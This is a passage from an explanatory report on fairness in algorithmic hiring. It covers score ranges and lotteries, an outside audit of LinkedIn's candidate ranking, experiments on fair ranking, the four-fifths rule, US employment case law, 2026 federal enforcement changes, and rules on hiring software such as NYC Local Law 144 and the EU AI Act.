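Ranges protect candidates only from errors that the employer has allowed for. Suppose evaluators take 5 points off the third candidate's score without anyone knowing, so that the true range is 69 to 75 instead of 64 to 70. That candidate then has a 94% probability of being better than the one who scored 68. But the employer still sees a 67, so the candidate's chance of ranking above the other is zero if the employer sorts by score, 35% at φ = 1 and 50% by lottery. The lottery comes closest to 94% only because it ignores score differences between candidates whose ranges overlap.

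Salem and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't account for undetectable errors, and that two reasonable ways of building ranges may lead to different selections. Singh and colleagues accept that if the probabilities are biased against a group, a ranking that is fair according to those probabilities will be unfair to that group.

Singh and colleagues reply that their approach makes the assumptions visible. Suppose an admissions officer believes that wealthy applicants have inflated test scores because they can afford tutors. Under this approach, the officer would write down how likely each level of merit is, given an applicant's score and family wealth, instead of subtracting points from the score. Others could then question those probabilities directly.

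An employer can account for a suspected bias in the same way, by adjusting the probabilities. If it thinks a 5-point markdown and no markdown are equally likely, the third candidate deserves a 65% chance, the average of the 35% and 94% chances in those two cases. The result is only as reliable as the employer's probabilities, just as a sensitivity analysis is only as reliable as its list of assumptions, but a critic can see that the employer used one half and argue for another number.

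#### Cautious employers

Wide score ranges may harm the people they are supposed to help. Salem and colleagues give an example in which one candidate's range is 80 to 90, because the software had little data on people like them, and another's is 85 to 87. The partial order leaves the two unranked. An employer worried about bad hires may compare only the lower ends, 80 and 85, and always reject the first candidate.

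Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) also consider employers who know how noisy each group's scores are. In the earlier example with unequal noise, an employer with this knowledge selected fewer people from the noisier group. Information about uncertainty can therefore lower a group's chances even if the employer is not prejudiced.

Salem and colleagues reply that ranges can also help employers find qualified people they would overlook using raw scores alone. They mention that an outside vendor could build the ranges and give the employer only the partial order. The hiring committee then couldn't penalise people for the width of their ranges, but it also couldn't check whether the vendor had set the widths sensibly.

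#### Fewer people from the underrepresented group

Using score ranges doesn't always raise the share of an underrepresented group among those selected. Suppose two candidates from group B, the underrepresented group, score 76 and 75, two from group A score 74 and 73, and there are two openings. Sorting by score selects both candidates from group B. With ranges of ±3, all four overlap, and a lottery among them selects one candidate from group B on average.

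Salem and colleagues diagram similar cases, in which one group has lower average scores and wider ranges. Using ranges instead of raw scores can benefit either group, depending on how the scores are spread. The researchers consider this an advantage because it distinguishes the method from a quota. An employer whose main aim is representation would see it as a weakness and should check how the ranges affect selection rates before adopting them.

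#### Lotteries for a single job

Singh and colleagues discuss why people may accept random rankings of films more easily than a lottery for a job. If a coin decides repeatedly between two equally good candidates, each wins about half the time. When it decides only once, both have an equal chance beforehand, but one ends up with nothing. It is also difficult or impossible to verify that an employer really drew lots for a single decision.

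Supporters of lotteries argue that the usual practice of choosing by small differences in score is no fairer. Choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is close to random, though the employer can defend the choice by pointing to a rule. A lottery at least gives both applicants a chance.

Applicants also usually apply for more than one job. Suppose ten employers use the same test and face the same near-tie. The candidate who scored 67 gets no interviews if all ten sort by score. If each employer independently gives that candidate a 35% chance, the probability of at least one interview is about 99%. Lotteries seem fairest when decisions repeat, as they do here for the applicant, even though each employer decides only once. This argument is weaker if one vendor makes a single draw and sends the result to every employer.

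#### The price of full fairness

Losses can be much larger than in the example with three candidates. Singh and colleagues describe a job portal that can recommend one person. One majority candidate has a known merit of 1. One minority candidate has a merit slightly above 1 and the rest have a merit of 0, but the portal has no information about which one is the best. With 20 minority candidates, a portal that follows φ = 1 must recommend each of them 5% of the time and never recommend the majority candidate, who is certainly not the best. The average merit of its recommendations is then about 0.05, compared with 1 if it always recommended the majority candidate.

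Singh and colleagues use the case to argue that fairness gives the portal a strong reason to learn more about the minority candidates. If the fair portal could identify the best one, its result would rise from 0.05 to just over 1, whereas a portal that always picks the candidate with the highest expected merit would gain almost nothing from the same information. They haven't proved that this holds in general. An employer could just as easily conclude that φ = 1 lowers its result too much and choose a lower value, or drop the fairness requirement.

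The rule also ignores how much better one candidate is than another. Suppose one grant applicant is certain to produce work worth 1, and another has a 1% chance of producing work worth 1,000 and otherwise produces nothing. The second applicant's expected value is 10, but at φ = 1 a funder may choose that applicant only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues reply that the funder has defined merit badly, and that if it wants exceptional results, it should rank applicants by their chance of achieving them. An employer faces the same choice when hiring for work in which a few people produce most of the value. If it defines merit as ordinary competence, a fair ranking will seldom pick applicants who will probably do poorly but could be exceptional.

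## What do audits and employment law accept as evidence?

An employer that adopts score ranges or lotteries still has to answer to outside auditors, regulators and rejected applicants who sue. These parties cannot see true ability either, so they rely mostly on outcomes they can count, such as how high a group appears in a ranking or what share of it is hired. Evidence about ability matters mainly when an employer has to defend a selection method in court.

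### An outside audit of LinkedIn's candidate search

Recruiters at more than a million companies use LinkedIn's recruiting software to search for candidates. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of those searches, done without LinkedIn's permission. LinkedIn retrieves people whose profiles match a search, then gives each a relevance score. The score combines estimates of whether the person is qualified and whether they would respond to the recruiter, so it doesn't measure ability alone.

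*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, by LinkedIn researchers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), describes the company's method for keeping each group's share of the top places close to its share of everyone retrieved. If 40% of the people retrieved are women, the first 10 places must include 4 women, and the first 12 must include 4 or 5. Each place goes to the highest scorer from the group that is furthest behind, so LinkedIn uses scores only to order people within a group. The method can't correct a retrieval stage that finds too few women.

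The auditors paid for the cheapest version of the recruiting software, which shows at most 1,000 results per search and hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the user. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, all from New York State. Some searches used only a job title. For others, a language model turned real job postings into detailed searches, which the auditors narrowed until they could see the whole list. They repeated many searches on five days and avoided opening profiles, because LinkedIn learns from what recruiters click.

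Two measures of representation compare a group's share of the top k places with its share of the whole list. One is the difference between the two shares. The other, called skew, is the natural logarithm of the top-k share divided by the whole-list share. If women make up 40% of a list but only 6 of the first 25 places (24%), their skew is ln(0.24 ÷ 0.40) = −0.51, and the men's is ln(0.76 ÷ 0.60) = +0.24. The lower of the two is the ranking's minimum skew. In LinkedIn's own test, its method improved the average minimum skew in the top 100 from −0.259, where a group has 77% of its expected share, to −0.011, where it has 99%.

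In nearly every detailed search, women were underrepresented in the first 25 places, but the gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th. For 12 searches with almost complete lists, the average minimum skew was significantly worse than −0.011 at the end of each of the first four pages.

That comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because minimum skew always measures the group that did worse. Suppose half the people in a very long list are women and the software ignores gender. Chance alone would give an average minimum skew of about −0.19 in the first 25 places. Even the most balanced ranking possible would score −0.04, because 25 places can't be split equally. Behzad and colleagues corrected for the unequal split, but a ranking that ignored gender would still fail their test. Stronger evidence is that women had the lower skew at every cut-off.

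Among people in the first 25 or 50 places on the first day, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of them on a later day. The auditors couldn't tell whether the people who dropped out had found jobs or LinkedIn had moved them down.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts for gender but does so less effectively near the top. The company may also have changed its method since 2019, as its later publications describe a search for remedies that don't use demographic information. The audit can't show whether the women were ranked lower than their ability deserved, because it didn't measure how well anyone would do the job.

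### When auditors guess who belongs to which group

LinkedIn doesn't publish its members' gender or race, so the auditors inferred both from names. For gender, they used American Social Security records of first names, then two commercial name services for the remaining names. Two of the researchers checked 5,700 profiles by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time.

Race was much harder to infer. The auditors used software that sorts names into four racial or ethnic groups, then had two people label 400 profiles using names and photographs. The labelers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with the software only 65.5% of the time on average. Reducing the categories to "white" and "other" raised the figures to 88% and 72%. LinkedIn has a similar problem because only about 6% of its American members have reported their race or ethnicity to it.

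Guessed group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Ghazimatin and colleagues' correction assumes that labeling errors are unrelated to scores within each true group. Under that assumption, labels that are right 95% of the time show 90% of the true gap, but labels that are right 72% of the time show only 44%, so a true gap of 20 points would look like about 9. Multiplying by 2.3 would recover the true gap but would also multiply the random error. The 72% is agreement with people who were also guessing, so the real accuracy could be higher or lower.

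The assumption is doubtful when software guesses race from names and the ranking may also depend on names. Suppose a ranking system favours white-sounding names, regardless of the candidate's race. Black candidates with such names would then rank higher than other Black candidates, and the auditor would label them white. These labelling errors would be related to rank, so multiplying the measured gap by 2.3 would overstate the gap between the true groups.

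### Does a fairer ranking change who gets chosen?

Audits of rankings matter because recruiters pay most attention to the top of a list. But recruiters can still pass over candidates the software moves up. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) point out in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* that LinkedIn tested how its fair ranking method affected business measures, but not whether it made hiring more equal.

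The researchers recruited 1,079 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to act as employers, using worker profiles from TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site. For each of three tasks (shopping, staffing an event and helping someone move), participants saw ten candidates, usually seven men and three women, and chose their top four. The researchers varied whether the list followed TaskRabbit's own ranking, a random order or LinkedIn's method. In some versions they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same.

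The fair ranking generally led participants to choose more people from the underrepresented group. It worked better when the underrepresented candidates had profiles similar to the others', and less well for jobs where participants had a persistent preference for one gender. The profiles were not always similar. In one of the three sets of candidates, the most experienced man had completed 634 tasks and the most experienced woman 141. Some participants said they had knowingly favoured one gender for one task and made up for it in another, so an audit of a single job might misrepresent how an employer treats people overall.

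A more recent experiment found that moving people up the list does not always give them an advantage. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) had 142 online workers in Europe choose one or three people from lists of 10 or 20 applicants. The applicants had European or non-European names, and the researchers made the two groups equally qualified. One ranking ordered applicants by fitness for the job, another put Europeans first most of the time, and a third gave non-Europeans the same preference. The table shows how much lower a non-European's chance of being shortlisted was than a European's, as a percentage of the European's chance.

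| Ranking | Shortfall, all conditions | Shortfall where participants chose mostly from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans favoured | 22% | 41% |
| By fitness | 12% | 19% |
| Non-Europeans favoured | 1% | 2% |

The two rankings that favoured a group did so equally strongly in opposite directions, but the one that favoured non-Europeans only brought them roughly level in shortlisting. An auditor of that ranking would have reported a strong tilt towards non-Europeans by measuring visibility, but almost equal treatment by measuring shortlisting. The order mattered little when participants looked further down the list, which they did more often when the applicants were similar to one another or when full profiles were visible without a click.

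Equal candidates were also hard to define in the experiment. Some non-European applicants, meant to be as qualified as the rest, had foreign employers and universities and described the same jobs in less common words, such as "line operator" for "factory operative". Raters who could not see names or organisations gave them 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.28 for non-Europeans who had long lived in Europe. The first group was shortlisted 12% of the time and the second 18%, and part of that gap may reflect how qualified they seemed on paper.

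The online workers were not recruiters and had no job to fill. Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience, most of whom read the list from the top down. Four thought neither the order nor applicants' demographics would affect their choices. Others assumed that local applicants would fit in better or that relocation was risky, which could explain why a higher place on the list doesn't always lead to an interview.

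### The four-fifths rule in use

American agencies have usually looked at selection rates instead of rankings. Under the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 7 of 50 from group B, the selection rates are 20% and 14%. Group B's rate is 70% of group A's, which is below the threshold.

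- Group A's selection rate is 20 ÷ 100 = 20%.
- Group B's selection rate is 7 ÷ 50 = 14%.
- The impact ratio is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70, below the threshold of 0.80.

One more interview for group B would raise its rate to 16% and the ratio to exactly 0.80. In a pool this small, a gap as large as the original would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the employer treated both groups alike. At large employers, the ratio can pass even when the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In Kline and colleagues' study of large American firms, contact rates of 25.1% and 23.0% give a ratio of 0.92, which passes, although the researchers had assigned the names at random. The Guidelines allow for both problems by telling agencies to consider statistical significance and practical importance as well as the ratio.

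The ratio ignores ability, so it can't show whether a gap is justified. It was 0.41 in both worlds described earlier. It also can't show whether a remedy is sound, since the employer could reach 0.80 by interviewing one more group B applicant chosen at random. Salem and colleagues argue that simply applying the rule when screening ignores candidates' quality, leaves the errors in their scores uncorrected, and can set up the added candidates to fail.

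Balanced final results do not protect an employer from a claim over one step of its selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates passed a written test for promotion, so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white rate. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that Black candidates who failed the test could still challenge it, because the law protects each person the test excluded.

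### Showing that a test is job-related

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It covers *disparate treatment*, meaning intentional discrimination, and *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice excludes one group at a higher rate than another. In a disparate-impact case, the applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less impact.

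Evidence of ability matters when an employer must prove that a requirement is job-related. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Employees who had never met these requirements, but had got those jobs before they were introduced, were doing satisfactory work. The court therefore had evidence of how the kind of people the new rule would reject performed on the job, which most employers lack.

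In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the company had compared its test scores with supervisors' rankings of employees. The Supreme Court objected that nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied, and that the study covered experienced white workers while the company gave the tests to new applicants, who were younger and often not white. The first objection describes an unreliable proxy, and the second describes a problem that machine learning researchers named "selective labels" decades later.

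The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. A criterion-related study compares test scores with later job performance, so it needs performance data. A content study shows that the test is a sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job requires. Employers can therefore sometimes defend a test without performance data if they have analysed the job carefully. This is much harder for software that scores whole résumés, because a résumé is not a sample of the work.

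Performance data may not settle the matter either, because supervisors who share a test's bias will give ratings that support it.

### Correcting scores under American law

Salem and colleagues describe a "hiring paradox" in which employers risk one kind of legal claim if they do nothing about a gap and another if they correct it. In 2020 the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors questioned whether Microsoft's plan to double its number of Black managers was discriminatory. At about the same time, Microsoft agreed to pay $3 million to settle that office's findings of hiring disparities against Asian applicants.

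Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to the practice of reporting applicants' percentile rank within their own racial group. Even if the scores are biased, an employer may not multiply group B's test scores by β or reach demographic parity by setting a lower cut-off for one group.

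*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after seeing a test's results. In New Haven's exam for promotion to fire lieutenant, 58% of white candidates, 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The city threw out the results, fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, and candidates who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a lawsuit before it can take a race-conscious step like this. The Black and Hispanic pass rates were far below the four-fifths threshold, which is 80% of the white rate, but that was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

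An employer in World 1, where evaluators mark group B down, would have trouble meeting that standard with its impact ratio alone. To justify acting on race, it would need evidence such as group B hires outperforming other hires with the same scores, and it might not have enough hires to show that.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) is more permissive and relies instead on evidence of imbalance in the workforce. A California county agency promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion because the agency had followed a moderate, temporary plan to correct an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job. The agency did not have to show that it had discriminated in the past or that the interview scores were biased.

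Voluntary affirmative action has become legally riskier for employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded its 1979 guidelines on the practice, effective 6 July 2026. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). *Johnson* remains a Supreme Court precedent, which the EEOC cannot overrule. The Rooney rule is also open to legal challenge, because EEOC guidance from March 2025 lists placement on an interview slate among the decisions in which employers may not discriminate.

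#### Banding and score ranges

Courts have been more receptive to banding, which treats similar scores as tied. In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court let San Francisco band police exam scores and consider race as one of several factors within a band. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), another appeals court compared banding to giving letter grades instead of exact marks.

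Salem and colleagues argue that score ranges fit this line of cases because the employer acknowledges that its scores are imprecise rather than adding points to one group's results. They say that giving each candidate a separate range treats people as individuals, which is a goal of Title VII, whereas a single β treats everyone in a group alike. They doubt, for instance, that Chinese, Indian and Filipino applicants all face the same amount of bias.

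The argument is strongest when the ranges come from something other than group membership, such as disagreement between interviewers. It is weaker when an employer widens the range for all women because it has less data on them, or shifts the range up because it believes their scores are too low. A court could see either as altering test results because of sex, whatever the statistical reason. Opponents can also point out that the bands in those cases were equally wide.

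The *Ricci* opinion states that New Haven could not have grouped scores into bands after seeing the results to make minority candidates' scores appear higher. But it allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer that wants to use score bands therefore faces less legal risk if it chooses the method in advance, documents the measurement error that justifies it and applies it to everyone.

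### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The statute still allows disparate-impact claims, but federal agencies now largely oppose them. Executive Order 14281 (April 2025) directs the EEOC to remove such claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, tests and background checks would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness", Mondaq reports. This would reverse the burden described above. Employers would no longer need outcome data to defend a test, and rejected applicants, who rarely have access to performance records, would have to show that the test had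 no plausible link to the job.

According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, former agency leaders responded that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII. The opinion does not bind courts, and private applicants can still sue under the statute.

The EEOC is moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The agency's agenda projected a final rule rescinding its interpretive sections in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission of its disparate-impact guidelines to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July. NT Lakis'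 *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods.

Gaps in selection rates still have some value as evidence. Ogletree describes new rules from several departments for organisations that receive federal money. The rules end liability for unintentional disparate impact but allow a statistical disparity to help prove intentional discrimination.

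Investigators may have less data on the makeup of companies' workforces in future. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year by job category (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reports never covered applicants or their ability, but investigators used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

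### Rules aimed at hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether applicants can sue a software company instead of each employer that used its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, within an hour of applying. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday denies that its software discriminates or makes the hiring decisions.

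At those stages Mobley did not have to present evidence of selection rates or of anyone's ability. To win the age claim, the applicants would need to prove that Workday's recommendations disadvantaged older people, and that proof depends on records held by Workday and its customers. Age claims fall under a different law from Title VII, with an easier defence. The employer has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, rather than that its test was a business necessity.

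New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits to report selection rates but not evidence of validity. An employer that relies heavily on automated tools to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio. City guidance doesn't let auditors infer applicants' sex or race, so the name-based methods in the LinkedIn audit would not qualify.

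For tools that produce scores, the city's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a gap in who gets interviews. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's average is 0.25 lower. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.82, which is above four-fifths. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it selects 12.2% of group A and 7.8% of group B, a ratio of 0.64, which is well below four-fifths.

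The European Union's AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, check their data for possible biases, keep technical records, state how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. They generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The Act sets no impact ratio and does not require a study comparing scores with job performance. Under strict conditions, it also allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This would avoid some of the errors that come from guessing these characteristics.

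The EU AI Act's data requirements are hard to meet without ground truth. Training data must be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Hiring records are incomplete because they lack outcomes for rejected applicants. An accuracy figure may measure only how well a system copies past recruiters' decisions. The requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.
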